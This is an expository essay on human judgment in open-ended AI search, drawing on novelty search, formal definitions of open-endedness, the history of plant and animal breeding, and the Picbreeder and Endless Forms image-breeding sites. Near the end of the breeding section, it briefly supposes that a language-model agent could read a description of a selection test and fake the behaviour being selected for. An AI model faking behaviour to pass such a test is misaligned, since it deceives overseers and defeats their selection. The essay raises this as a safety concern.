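# Keeping humans as judges of what is interesting in open-ended AI systems

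## What does it mean for people to judge what is interesting?

Open-ended search keeps generating new things without converging on a fixed goal. AI researchers call these things artifacts, which can be images, programs, tasks for a robot, theorems or trained agents. Biological evolution is the usual model because it has no final objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that technology, mathematics and art don't have one either.

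Open-ended AI systems produce far more artifacts than anyone can build on, so something, whether a formula, a language model or a person, has to pick the ones that deserve further work. An artifact is interesting to the extent that it is judged worth exploring further. Interestingness differs from novelty, because an artifact can be new but pointless, and from performance on a set goal, because an artifact can fail at its current task and still lead to later discoveries. A system can produce more than people can review and may learn what attracts their attention. Whether people can keep judging what is interesting then depends on where in the process they do it.

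### The loop, and why goals can mislead it

Evolutionary search repeats three steps: selection, variation and retention. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used it to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. Each controller is a small neural network that steers the robot for a fixed time. A program scores every controller by where its robot ended up and picks the high scorers as parents (selection). It copies the parents with random changes, sometimes adding a connection to the network (variation). The copies keep what worked in the parents (retention), and the next round starts from them. In interactive evolution, a person looks at the results and picks the parents instead. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures this way.

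The obvious way to score a maze robot is by how close it gets to the exit. On a maze whose dead ends run near the exit, selecting parents by that score solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting them at random solved it in 4. The robots that came closest were stuck in dead ends, and robots on the right path scored lower because that path first leads away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley compare this with a woven finger trap, which releases the fingers only after the wearer pushes them further in. A stepping stone is an artifact whose value lies in what is later built from it. It need not resemble what it leads to, so selecting for resemblance to the goal tends to discard stepping stones.

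Novelty search, their remedy, drops the goal and rewards being different. The program keeps an archive, a store of past artifacts that were unusual when they appeared, and compares each newcomer with the archive and the current population. The novelty score of an artifact x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

A high score means x is in a region the search has rarely visited. If the score passes a threshold, x enters the archive, and points near it score lower from then on. For a two-legged robot, falling over in a new way earns a reward at first. Once the search has used up the ways of falling, only a robot that stays upright for a while can do something new.

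Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on the deceptive maze, after an average of 35,109 trials of a controller. On an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search was about three times faster.

The method has no goal, but a person still has to decide which differences between robots matter, and the function "dist" encodes that decision. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different if they finished in different places. When they instead compared only the robots' final distances from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same.

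### Why novelty is not enough

Lehman and Stanley also removed two outer walls from the maze. Robots could now wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about walls or corridors. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs. (Rewarding closeness to the exit managed 2 of 100, so the goal was no help either.)

A screen of random noise is the extreme case. If the distance function compares pixels, every new frame is far from every stored one, and the score stays high indefinitely. Researchers who build curious agents call this the noisy-TV problem. Their agents earn reward when their predictions are wrong, and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that such an agent would keep watching a television showing white noise, or a coin being flipped. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by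 putting a television that changes channel at random into a simulated maze, and lists randomness as a serious limitation of rewarding surprise. Prediction error includes both errors that more experience can correct and errors caused by randomness, which remain however much the agent learns. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Curiosity-Critic*, for example, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate the part of the error caused by randomness so that they can subtract it from the reward.

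Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that data is interesting to an observer as long as that observer is still getting better at describing it compactly. His examples of boring data are permanent darkness, which is perfectly predictable, and white noise, which is perfectly unpredictable. Neither leaves an agent anything to learn. Because interest depends on what the observer can still learn, the same data can bore an expert but absorb a student, and may bore the student too a year later.

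Newer systems provide some evidence too. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a population of language-model agents that make artifacts and can build on one another's. Two of its experimental conditions produced more novelty but less complexity, with average complexity scores of 0.63 and 0.60. The most complex artifacts, at 0.73, came from a condition in which agents extended existing ones.

However, a task can be new and learnable without being interesting to people. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe a household robot that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly different configurations. Each arrangement is new and the robot can learn it, but nobody would call the activity worthwhile. They propose filtering out such tasks with a model of interestingness, a language model that predicts what people would find worth learning.

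### A definition that needs an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) turned these intuitions into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. This position paper argues from known systems and reports no new experiments, but others have adopted its definition, including Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

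The observer watches artifacts arrive one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, meaning how badly a prediction made after the first t artifacts misses the artifact that arrives at a later time T. E stands for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze what the observer knows today, and however surprising some future artifact would be, a more surprising one comes after it. The system is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

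E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer's experience varies. Having seen more of the past makes the same artifact easier to predict.

A fair coin is not novel to an observer who has worked out that it is fair, even though each flip is unpredictable. With loss measured in bits, the observer expects to lose one bit on the next flip and one bit on the millionth, so later flips are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The coin was learnable only until the observer had the odds right. Hughes and colleagues add a variant, a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels. Every switch can bring novelty, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the television is not learnable.

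A light that repeats red, green, blue fails sooner. After a cycle or two, the observer predicts every future flash with zero loss, so no later flash will be more surprising and further watching can't reduce the loss.

A growing body of mathematics roughly meets both conditions, novelty and learnability, for a reader who has got as far as algebra. It is novel because calculus would surprise this reader, and measure theory, which comes later, would surprise them more. It is learnable because further reading makes a given result easier to predict. A reader who has gone on to the definition of a derivative, for example, will anticipate the chain rule better than one who stopped at algebra. Real mathematics breaks the strict version of learnability, since a paper on knots may not improve a reader's grasp of prime numbers, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser condition in which more history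 only rarely makes prediction worse. The reader also has to remember earlier results, because someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule hard again.

Judgments of what is interesting depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could not learn to understand them. An engineering student would find them both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand them all but find none of them new. Hughes and colleagues call the observer a free parameter, but they hold that human observers must come first where safety is concerned. Choosing an observer includes choosing a loss function, which determines which features of an artifact count. A research student reading papers, for example, attends to the methods and ignores the fonts. If the loss depended on the positions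 of forks, a system that set ever larger and more intricate dinner tables might count as open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward, and measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount at a steady rate. With a thousand possible actions, it can never exceed about ten bits, which is enough to identify the best action, no matter how much else there is to learn. This definition ties open-endedness to usefulness, but it relies on a reward that somebody specified beforehand, which an open-ended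 search usually lacks. The objection seems right, but the definition still leaves the judgment of what is worthwhile to whoever specifies the reward.

### Where a person can stand

In the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the observer watches and predicts but may not intervene. A system could therefore be open-ended for people who have no influence on it. Judging what is interesting requires more than watching and predicting, and whether people do it depends on their position.

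People judge most directly when they choose the parents of the next generation. Less directly, they label examples, and a model trained on the labels does the choosing, applying the labellers' taste to artifacts that no labeller has seen. Hughes and colleagues call such a model a proxy observer when it sits inside the system and guides it on behalf of the people outside. In implicit selection, the system treats what users use, keep or buy as a vote, so they can steer a search without knowing it. Engineers set the rules, including the distance function, the loss, the range of things the system can make and when it stops. A reviewer may also examine an artifact before release and can block it.

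Human selection, in which people choose what the search builds on next, differs from human review, in which people check an artifact before anyone uses it. Suppose a system invents molecules and a chemist refuses to let one be made. The molecule may well stay in the archive, and the search may derive others from it. The chemist has controlled what leaves the system but not where the search goes, unless the refusal also affects which molecules the search builds on. Conversely, a person may sensibly select an artifact that no reviewer would release, because it is a good stepping stone to later ones.

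Reviews also become outdated in an open-ended system, because people learn relatively little about later artifacts by approving an earlier one. Sheth and colleagues treat safety as a property that changes over time. An artifact can pose an acceptable level of risk when people assess it, while a later, more novel artifact from the same system exceeds that level.

### Three tests

"Human in the loop" systems differ a good deal in what they leave to the human. Three questions help sort them: whether human choices change what is built next, whether people can keep pace, and whether their choices reflect what is valuable when the search adapts to them.

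We can test whether choices influence a search by replacing them with random ones. When Lehman and Stanley ran this control on their maze, the search succeeded in 4 of 40 runs with random selection, compared with 39 of 40 with the novelty score. If replacing a person's choices with random ones produces much the same artifacts, the person was not directing the search, even if that was their official role.

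Judging every result can take a person too long. A successful run on the deceptive maze took about 35,000 trials, so a person who spent ten seconds on each would need some 97 hours for a single run on a toy problem. People can judge a sample or look at results in groups instead, but it is then unclear how much they still steer the search. Understanding a result can also take longer than looking at it. Hughes and colleagues note that at some point an average Go player can no longer learn from AlphaZero, a program that trained by playing against itself. A judge in that position may be choosing among things whose merits they cannot see.

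The hardest of the three is about value. Zhang and colleagues use Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to explain why fixed formulas for interestingness keep producing trivial results. Lehman et al. report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that researchers often discover, from what evolution produces, that they asked for something far different from what they thought they were asking for. A person's choices are subject to the same pressure, even without any intention to deceive. If the person picks high-contrast pictures slightly more often, those pictures leave more offspring, and after enough rounds the person is choosing among pictures already selected for contrast. Asking people to rate a fixed set of artifacts cannot reveal this, however well they rate them. The test has to run for many generations, with the search responding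 to the picks, and compare the picks with a separate measure of value.

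## What does the breeding of plants and animals show about steering evolution?

People have bred plants and animals for thousands of years by choosing which ones reproduce. Breeding is the longest record of human-steered evolution, and a few breeders kept measurements for a hundred generations. Breeders only do the selecting, while mating and mutation produce variation and inheritance passes the selected traits on. For most of this history, nobody knew how variation or inheritance worked.

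### Selection with and without a plan

Darwin (1859), in *On the Origin of Species*, distinguishes two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents with a definite goal, such as a strain better than any in the country. In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from their best animals with no wish to alter the breed. For example, a man who wants good pointers gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own. If many owners do this for long enough, the breed changes anyway. Darwin cites two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners had bred them from the same stock for over fifty years. Neither owner wanted a new strain, but the flocks had come to look like different varieties.

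Unconscious selection is real steering, although nobody is steering towards anything. Implicit selection in software relies on the same effect.

Darwin also saw that breeders can't plan to develop a trait until they have seen some hint of it. He writes that nobody would try to make a fantail pigeon before seeing a bird with a slightly unusual tail, and that the person who first bred from such a bird never dreamed what its descendants would become. The odd tail was a stepping stone to the fantail, but at the time the breeder kept the bird because they liked it, not because they had a fantail in mind.

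### The breeder's equation

Quantitative geneticists, who study traits shaped by many genes, predict the result of one round of selection with the breeder's equation. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, sets it out:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus that of the population they came from. The response R is the offspring's average minus that same population average. The heritability h² is V_A/V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_A is the part due to additive genetic effects, which parents pass on predictably.

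Suppose a population averages 100 on some trait and the breeder picks parents that average 110, so S is 10. If the heritability is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the next generation averages 103. The parents' other seven points came from things their offspring do not inherit, such as good feeding. If the heritability were zero, the offspring would still average 100, however carefully the breeder chose. Someone who picks pictures for a program to mutate has the same problem if the mutations destroy what that person liked about the pictures.

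Strictly, the equation holds for only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene variant is and so changes V_A. Geneticists extend it to later generations by assuming that infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect, so that selection hardly changes the frequency of any one variant. Hill calls this assumption practical but biologically unrealistic, though dairy breeders have used it successfully for decades.

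### A century of maize

In 1896 C.G. Hopkins started four lines of maize at the University of Illinois from a single variety, Burr's White. Breeders selected one line for high oil in the kernel, one for low oil, one for high protein and one for low protein. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, follows the lines through 2005, when the high-oil line had gone through 106 generations. In each generation the breeders chemically analysed individual ears and bred from about one in five, most recently 12 out of 60.

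Oil rose from 4.7% to 22.4% of the kernel in the high-oil line after a hundred generations, and protein rose from 10.9% to 26.9% in the high-protein line. By generation 61, the lines were already outside the range of any unselected maize. The two high lines were still responding to selection after a century, while the low lines stopped responding after generation 76. Hill notes that the low-oil line had almost no oil left, and that the low-protein line was presumably near the minimum a viable seed needs.

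Dudley concludes that progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted. His main explanation is that many genes affect each trait and the favourable variants were rare in Burr's White, so selection could bring together variants scattered across the founding plants. Interactions between genes probably helped, and Hill adds that new mutations must have contributed too.

Selection became less effective over time. Realised heritability for oil, calculated afterwards by dividing the change per generation by how far the chosen ears differed from their generation's average, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The high-oil line still gained about 1.6 grams of oil per kilogram in each later generation, compared with 2.2 at the start. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears then had to exceed the average by roughly 20 grams per kilogram, up from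 4 or 5 at the start.

What breeders can select also depends on growing conditions. After they began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's protein content rose by 2.6 grams per kilogram per generation, up from 1.4. Dudley's explanation is that plants with genes for high protein could express them only when they had enough nitrogen, so breeders could not identify those plants without it.

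After 48 generations, the Illinois breeders also started selecting part of each maize line in the opposite direction, to find out whether the line had used up its variation. The reversed lines responded, so half a century of selection had not committed the maize to one direction, though the reversed low-oil line changed little at first. Seven generations later, the breeders reversed selection again in part of the reversed high-oil line, and it responded again.

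This is strong evidence that people can steer evolution towards a measurable target. A laboratory measured the oil, so nobody had to decide which ears were interesting. The work of Darwin's pigeon fanciers is closer to open-ended search, but they left no comparable data.

### Traits that nobody selected

Selecting one trait usually moves others. Geneticists call this a correlated response, and the same reasoning that gives the breeder's equation predicts it. If C is the genetic covariance between the selected trait and a second one (how far the inherited parts of the two vary together), the second trait changes by

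S × C/V_P

where V_P is still the variance of the selected trait. Take the earlier example, with S = 10, and let V_P be 100 and C be −20. The selected trait rises by 3 and the second trait falls by 2, whether or not anyone is measuring it.

In the high-protein maize, starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4% of the kernel between generations 67 and 99. Part of the drop occurred because a kernel with more protein has less room for starch. But Dudley reports that, in a cross of the high- and low-protein lines, more than 80% of the chromosome regions associated with protein were also associated with starch.

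Breeding did more harm in chickens raised for meat. Hill gives figures from a trial that raised a 1957 strain and a commercial 2001 strain on the same modern feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed 0.81 kg and the 2001 strain 3.95 kg, with genetic change accounting for at least 80% of the difference. Intensive selection also damaged the birds' leg strength and viability. Breeders later selected for those traits too, and both have improved. I think the most useful lesson here is that a harmful side effect can be reversible, but only after someone has noticed it, measured it and agreed to give up some growth to correct it.

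Nobody will do that if the harm comes with a trait people like. Darwin remarks that breeders can hardly select anything except what is visible from outside, and rarely care about what is internal. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs wanted a flat face. Shortening the skull crowds the airway, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Each buyer who picks the flattest face in the litter adds a little unconscious selection to the breeder's methodical selection.

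Breeders sometimes go wrong by judging individuals when they should judge groups. Hens in shared cages peck one another, at times to death, so a hen may lay more than her cage-mates partly because she keeps them from the food. A breeder who picks the best individual layers can end up breeding aggressive hens. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir housed each family of hens in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole, so a hen who injured her sisters lowered her own chances of becoming a parent. This produced gentler hens without Muir having to score gentleness. Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the fourth, roughly the rate among unselected hens that lived alone, and egg production rose.

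### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment in breeding for behaviour began in Siberia in 1959. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, wanted to know whether breeding foxes for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, patched coats and curled tails that many domestic animals share. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His team did not train the animals, so that any change would come from breeding. Each month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, and at seven or eight months the team graded the foxes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In later years, the team bred only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

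The judges had written their scale for the foxes they knew, and within a few years selection produced foxes beyond its top class. By the sixth generation, some whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added a class, the "domesticated elite". It held 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes how much of this began in Siberia. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s show people holding friendly ones. Soviet fur farms imported Canadian stock in 1928. Researchers analysed mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all 24 carried Canadian lineages.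 Popular accounts often say the experiment turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations, but Trut herself wrote that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes.

The evidence that selection caused the side effects is weaker than the evidence that it caused the tameness. Lord and colleagues found white patches in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%, but the source of these figures gives no significance tests. Floppy ears were very rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%). In populations this small, chance alone can make a gene common. There is also no evidence that the tamest foxes are the ones with patches, as there should be if selection for tameness caused them. Trut rejects the criticism, saying in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, from Science News, that her group visited the fur farms repeatedly and that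 the spots "arose only under selection for tameness". Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also disputes Lord and colleagues' evaluation.

Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ heritably in their social development, so the criticism does not undermine the evidence of behavioural change. The speed of that change is harder to generalise, because selection worked on variation already in the population, in animals whose ancestors had tolerated cages for decades. When Belyaev tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

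### Dogs, bees and toads

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use cases like these to ask whether people can control an open-ended process. They treat biological evolution as an open-ended search that produced wolves and foxes. Breeders then turned wolves into friendly dogs, and the Siberian team made foxes tame in about 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as a sign that directed selection can reshape agents after an open-ended search has produced them. If so, the search may not need to aim for safe agents from the start.

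The foxes are better evidence for this than dogs are. Trut points out that nobody knows how far people domesticated wolves on purpose. Wolves that tolerated humans may have moved in around settlements and changed under natural selection, in which case breeders are only partly responsible for how friendly dogs are.

Ecoffet and colleagues give two cautionary examples alongside the hopeful ones. The first is "killer bees", which came from an attempt to increase honey production. Researchers in Brazil had imported African honeybees to breed with European ones, and in 1957 some swarms escaped, mated with local bees and began to spread through the Americas. The second is the cane toad, which Australian authorities released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads did great ecological damage and did not solve the beetle problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that people should be humble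 about predicting effects in complex ecologies.

I think the toads and bees are warnings about failures of release, which human review is supposed to prevent, rather than about choosing parents badly. Nobody bred the toads for the job, and the bees became a disaster when their breeders stopped controlling which bees mated. The dogs and foxes are successes of human selection, but success at selection is little evidence that people can prevent such failures. Trut mentions that several tame foxes escaped from the farm over the years and that all of them came back, unlike the bees.

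### How far the comparison carries

Breeders got these results without understanding the underlying genetics. Hopkins did not know which genes affected oil, and Hill describes much of quantitative genetics as work on a "black box". This gives some reason to hope that people can steer systems too complicated to inspect. The side effects should carry over to such systems too, because they require only selection and traits that are inherited together, and a program that mutates neural networks has many such traits.

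But plants and animals breed slowly. Maize and foxes produce about one generation a year. Breeders therefore had time to notice lame chickens, argue about them and change course before the flock had changed much. The Siberian team took forty years to raise some 45,000 foxes, while novelty search used a comparable number of trials to solve its maze once. A fault that breeders would have spotted in the third year could spread through a digital population before anyone had looked at it.

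Most breeders could also physically confine what they bred. A caged fox has no offspring unless its keeper lets it mate, and maize kept in a storeroom doesn't reproduce. The bees show that a breeding plan has little effect once the animals can reproduce outside it. The same could happen with software, which is easier to copy than a bee.

Finally, the animals did not reason about what the breeder wanted. Selection can still reward the wrong behaviour, as Muir's problem shows, since a hen who pecks her rivals knows nothing about egg counts. But a fox could not fake friendliness to pass the test, because it could not work out that its behaviour at seven months would decide whether it bred. An agent built on a language model may be able to read a description of the test and fake the behaviour being selected for.

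## How did Picbreeder and Endless Forms let people steer evolution?

A computer can draw the offspring of a chosen picture almost at once, whereas Belyaev's team waited a year for each generation of foxes. But people who bred pictures on a screen usually stopped after 10 or 20 generations, because looking and choosing are tiring. Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, got past this limit by letting people continue breeding from pictures that others had made. Endless Forms applied the same idea to three-dimensional objects in 2011.

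### From Biomorphs to the fatigue limit

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the program that started the field and described it in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew branching figures called Biomorphs from a few genes, which set the number and angles of the branches. The user picked a figure, and the program mutated its genes and drew the offspring. After repeated picks, some shapes looked like insects. The artist Karl Sims later bred pictures by mutating the equations that determined the colour of each pixel. Adding time as a variable turned the pictures into films. In his 1993 public exhibit *Genetic Images*, visitors chose the next parents by standing in front of the screens they liked.

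*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers that followed. Researchers had bred melodies, car designs, faces of criminal suspects and settings for hearing aids. In each case a person could recognise a good result but not write a formula for one. People may rate the same picture differently from one day to the next, but when researchers measured this inconsistency and simulated its effects, it hardly affected the search. Takagi's explanation is that many results look the same to a person, so the search only has to reach the right region.

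Fatigue was the more serious problem, and Takagi put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also had to be small, because a screen has room for only so many pictures and a listener can remember only so many tunes played one after another. One program in his survey showed 20 pictures per generation, so a user who lasted 20 generations would have seen 400 pictures. If the pictures worth finding lie more than 20 generations from a random start, someone working alone will rarely reach them.

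### How Picbreeder draws an image

Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, describe the website they built at the University of Central Florida and its first three years. Picbreeder doesn't store an image as a grid of colours. It stores a function that calculates the colour of any point:

(h, s, b) = f(x, y, d)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the point and d is its distance from the centre of the image. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. To draw the image, the program evaluates f once for every pixel.

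The function is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network whose nodes each apply a simple mathematical function. Picbreeder uses sine, cosine, the bell-shaped Gaussian, the S-shaped sigmoid and the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. A node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies its function and passes on the output.

If brightness is sin(10x), the image has vertical stripes, because the sine repeats as x increases. If it is sin(10d), where d is the distance from the centre, the image has rings. With sin(10x) + x, the stripes get brighter from left to right. A Gaussian of x makes the left half mirror the right, because it has the same value at x and −x. Picbreeder's images combine many such functions, and by 2010 the average published image had about 50 nodes and 147 connections. Secretan and colleagues chose the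 functions because symmetry, repetition and repetition with variation are common in nature. Faces are roughly symmetrical, and fingers repeat with variation.

This matters because there are about 10^1,444,943 possible 500-by-400-pixel images with 24-bit colour, and nearly all of them look like television static. A random CPPN tends to draw smooth shapes instead, but they seldom look like anything. Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, calls this space of images "desolate", and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes most of its images as uninterpretable blobs. Picbreeder's users still found thousands of interesting ones there.

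### How the networks grow

The NEAT algorithm (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, produces the offspring. It starts with very small networks and mutates them by changing the weight of a connection, adding a connection between two nodes, or inserting a node into an existing connection. If the user picks several parents, NEAT can also combine their networks.

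Nobody knows in advance how many nodes a network needs to draw a face, so a designer who fixed the number might choose too few, or too many for the search to work well. NEAT starts with a small network and adds to it. Each addition gives the image a new way to vary, while most of the existing network stays the same. In Picbreeder, the number of nodes rose with the number of generations behind an image (a correlation of 0.95).

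To steer evolution, users also needed offspring to inherit what they liked about the parent. Picbreeder helped by separating brightness from hue and saturation. The outline of an image depended only on brightness, so a mutation could recolour a butterfly without changing the shape of its wings. Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum (2018), in *Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations*, say this separation makes progress from one generation to the next more stable. Users could also restrict mutation to shape or to colour, and set the size of the changes with a slider.

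### Picking, publishing and branching

A Picbreeder user sees 15 images, selects between 1 and 14 as parents and presses "Evolve". The program then shows 15 of their offspring. If the user likes none of them, they can ask for another set or go back a generation. Once satisfied with an image, the user publishes it with a few tags, and other visitors can rate it.

Users can also continue evolving a published image, which Secretan and colleagues call branching. The user gets a copy of the image's network, breeds new images from it and publishes the result as a new image. The original stays on the site, so ten people can evolve the same face in ten directions without having to agree. Earlier group systems often merged everyone's preferences into a single choice, for instance by voting, which could produce images that nobody particularly liked.

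Branching also saves work. Secretan and colleagues describe a user who needed 40 generations to get from a random start to a landscape. Another landscape, branched from an existing one, took only 14 because it inherited the shoreline, skyline and general layout.

Stanley's best-known find shows how users could benefit from choices others had made for unrelated reasons. Hoping to breed more alien faces, he started from one that another user had bred. Over the following generations, the eyes moved down and became wheels, and he ended up with a car. He points out that he would never have picked the alien if he had been looking for a car, and that he would not have bred the alien himself. He says most of the site's top images have similar histories. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the same algorithm has also failed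 to recreate Picbreeder images when researchers gave it those images as targets.

Branching also selects for networks that produce interesting mutations. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that an image leaves published descendants only if users like it enough to continue it and then find changes interesting enough to publish. An attractive image whose mutations are all dull tends to have no descendants. Users therefore selected for variation even when they thought only about what looked good, much as the dog owners Darwin described changed a breed without meaning to.

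### What users bred in three years

Picbreeder opened to the public on 1 August 2007. Three years later it had over 7,500 published images, the product of more than 155,000 rounds of selection. Users had branched 88.1% of the images from earlier ones. Secretan and colleagues give these figures for the history of a published image:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generations in the session that produced it | 20.31 | 11 |
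| Generations in its whole ancestry | 151.16 | 135 |
| Earlier published sessions in its ancestry | 9.75 | 7 |

The median Picbreeder session lasted 11 generations, well within the range that Takagi gave for people working alone. Picbreeder's users seem to have tired about as quickly as anyone else, but someone else could start where they stopped, so the median image had 135 generations behind it.

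The site listed an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings averaging 3.0 or more. Of the 763 top-rated images, only 1.97%, or about 15, had 20 or fewer generations in their whole ancestry. Secretan and colleagues conclude that a single user working alone would have been unlikely to produce the others. That seems right, but longer evolution was only weakly associated with higher ratings. The other top-rated images averaged 153.92 generations, hardly more than the 151.16 for all published images. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was 0.088, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between number of nodes and average rating was little higher, at 0.12.

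Secretan and colleagues suggest that art may work this way in general, since people still admire the *Mona Lisa* after five centuries of later painting. There may also be too few ratings per image to learn much from. Images had 1.37 ratings on average and a median of one, so at least half could not have qualified as top-rated, however good they were.

Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images in general. Secretan and colleagues take this as support for promoting promising images on the front page. But top-rated images may have had more top-rated children just because more people branched them. An average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for images in general, and both ratios are about four to one.

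Most top-rated images on Picbreeder did not have a top-rated parent. The 763 top-rated images averaged 0.37 top-rated children each, so about 280 of them had a top-rated parent. The other 63% or so came from lesser-rated images or from a random start. If the site had kept only its favourites, users could not have bred most of its later favourites as they did. Picbreeder kept every image, and its front page showed eight at random alongside the popular ones, so someone might still find an unrated image and breed from it.

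### A few people did most of the work

The site had over 85,000 visits in those three years, but just over 500 people registered. Secretan and colleagues write that most visitors were "merely spectators". Many left before evolving anything, so the team added a button that let people start at once and publish anonymously. Anonymous users contributed 15.5% of the images.

Even among registered users, a few people contributed a large share of the images. The ten who published the most, about 2% of users, produced over half of the top-rated images. One person published more than 2,500, about a third of the collection. The average of 26.52 images per user can't include everyone who registered, because 500 people publishing that many would have produced over 13,000 images, more than the collection holds. The average makes sense only if roughly half of them published nothing.

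Influence was uneven as well. Each active user influenced an average of 2.30 others through branching, but the median was zero, so at least half influenced no one. The total also includes 827 images made by the team. The site started from these images and other users had built on them, so Secretan and colleagues could not remove them from the statistics. Some of the early direction therefore came from people who understood the system extremely well.

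Interest in the site seems to have faded later. Stanley reports a total of over 1,000 users after seven years. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 images published between the site's launch and its closure around 2016. If those records are nearly complete, users published about three quarters of the images in the first three years.

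People still directed how the images evolved, but calling them "the crowd" is misleading because a few dozen enthusiasts did most of the steering. They did it for enjoyment. Secretan and colleagues stress that entertainment was vital because users were unpaid, and they leave open whether a similar site could attract a larger core of active users.

### Endless Forms and solid objects

Jeff Clune, Jason Yosinski and Eugene Doan built Endless Forms in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University, and Clune presented the work at a conference in August 2011. According to *'Endless Forms' uses the Web to breed 3-D printable objects* (Ju, 2011), visitors saw a generation of objects, chose the ones they liked and bred the next generation from them. They could publish the results for other people to rate or evolve further. Visitors made lamps, butterflies, furniture and faces without any skill in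 computer-aided design.

The encoding extends Picbreeder's by one dimension. Tweraser and colleagues explain that the program divides a block of space into small cubes called voxels and evaluates the CPPN at each one. If the output exceeds a threshold, the voxel is solid, and otherwise it is empty:

voxel (x, y, z) is solid if f(x, y, z) > threshold

For example, if the output is high at the centre of the block and falls evenly with distance, the object is a ball. Adding a sine of the height to the output can give the ball ridges. A procedure called Marching Cubes then smooths the blocky surface. Each object rotates on the screen so the user can see every side. In a remake of the program, Tweraser and colleagues used a block of 10 × 10 × 15 voxels, so the network's output determines whether each of 1,500 voxels is filled.

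Users could order a 3D-printed copy of what they had bred, in materials including steel, silver, ceramic and sandstone. According to Big Think's *3-D Printing Made Easy*, a plastic model five to seven centimetres long typically cost under $10. Visitors could also trace an object's ancestry back to the random shape that began its lineage.

Endless Forms shows that the method extends to three-dimensional objects. It is harder to assess how well people steered it. Clune told Ju that complex shapes appeared "immediately" once his team had put the developmental encoding on a computer, but he was describing his own project in a university announcement. Ju gives no numbers of users, objects or generations to compare with Picbreeder's 151 generations per image or its very unequal participation.

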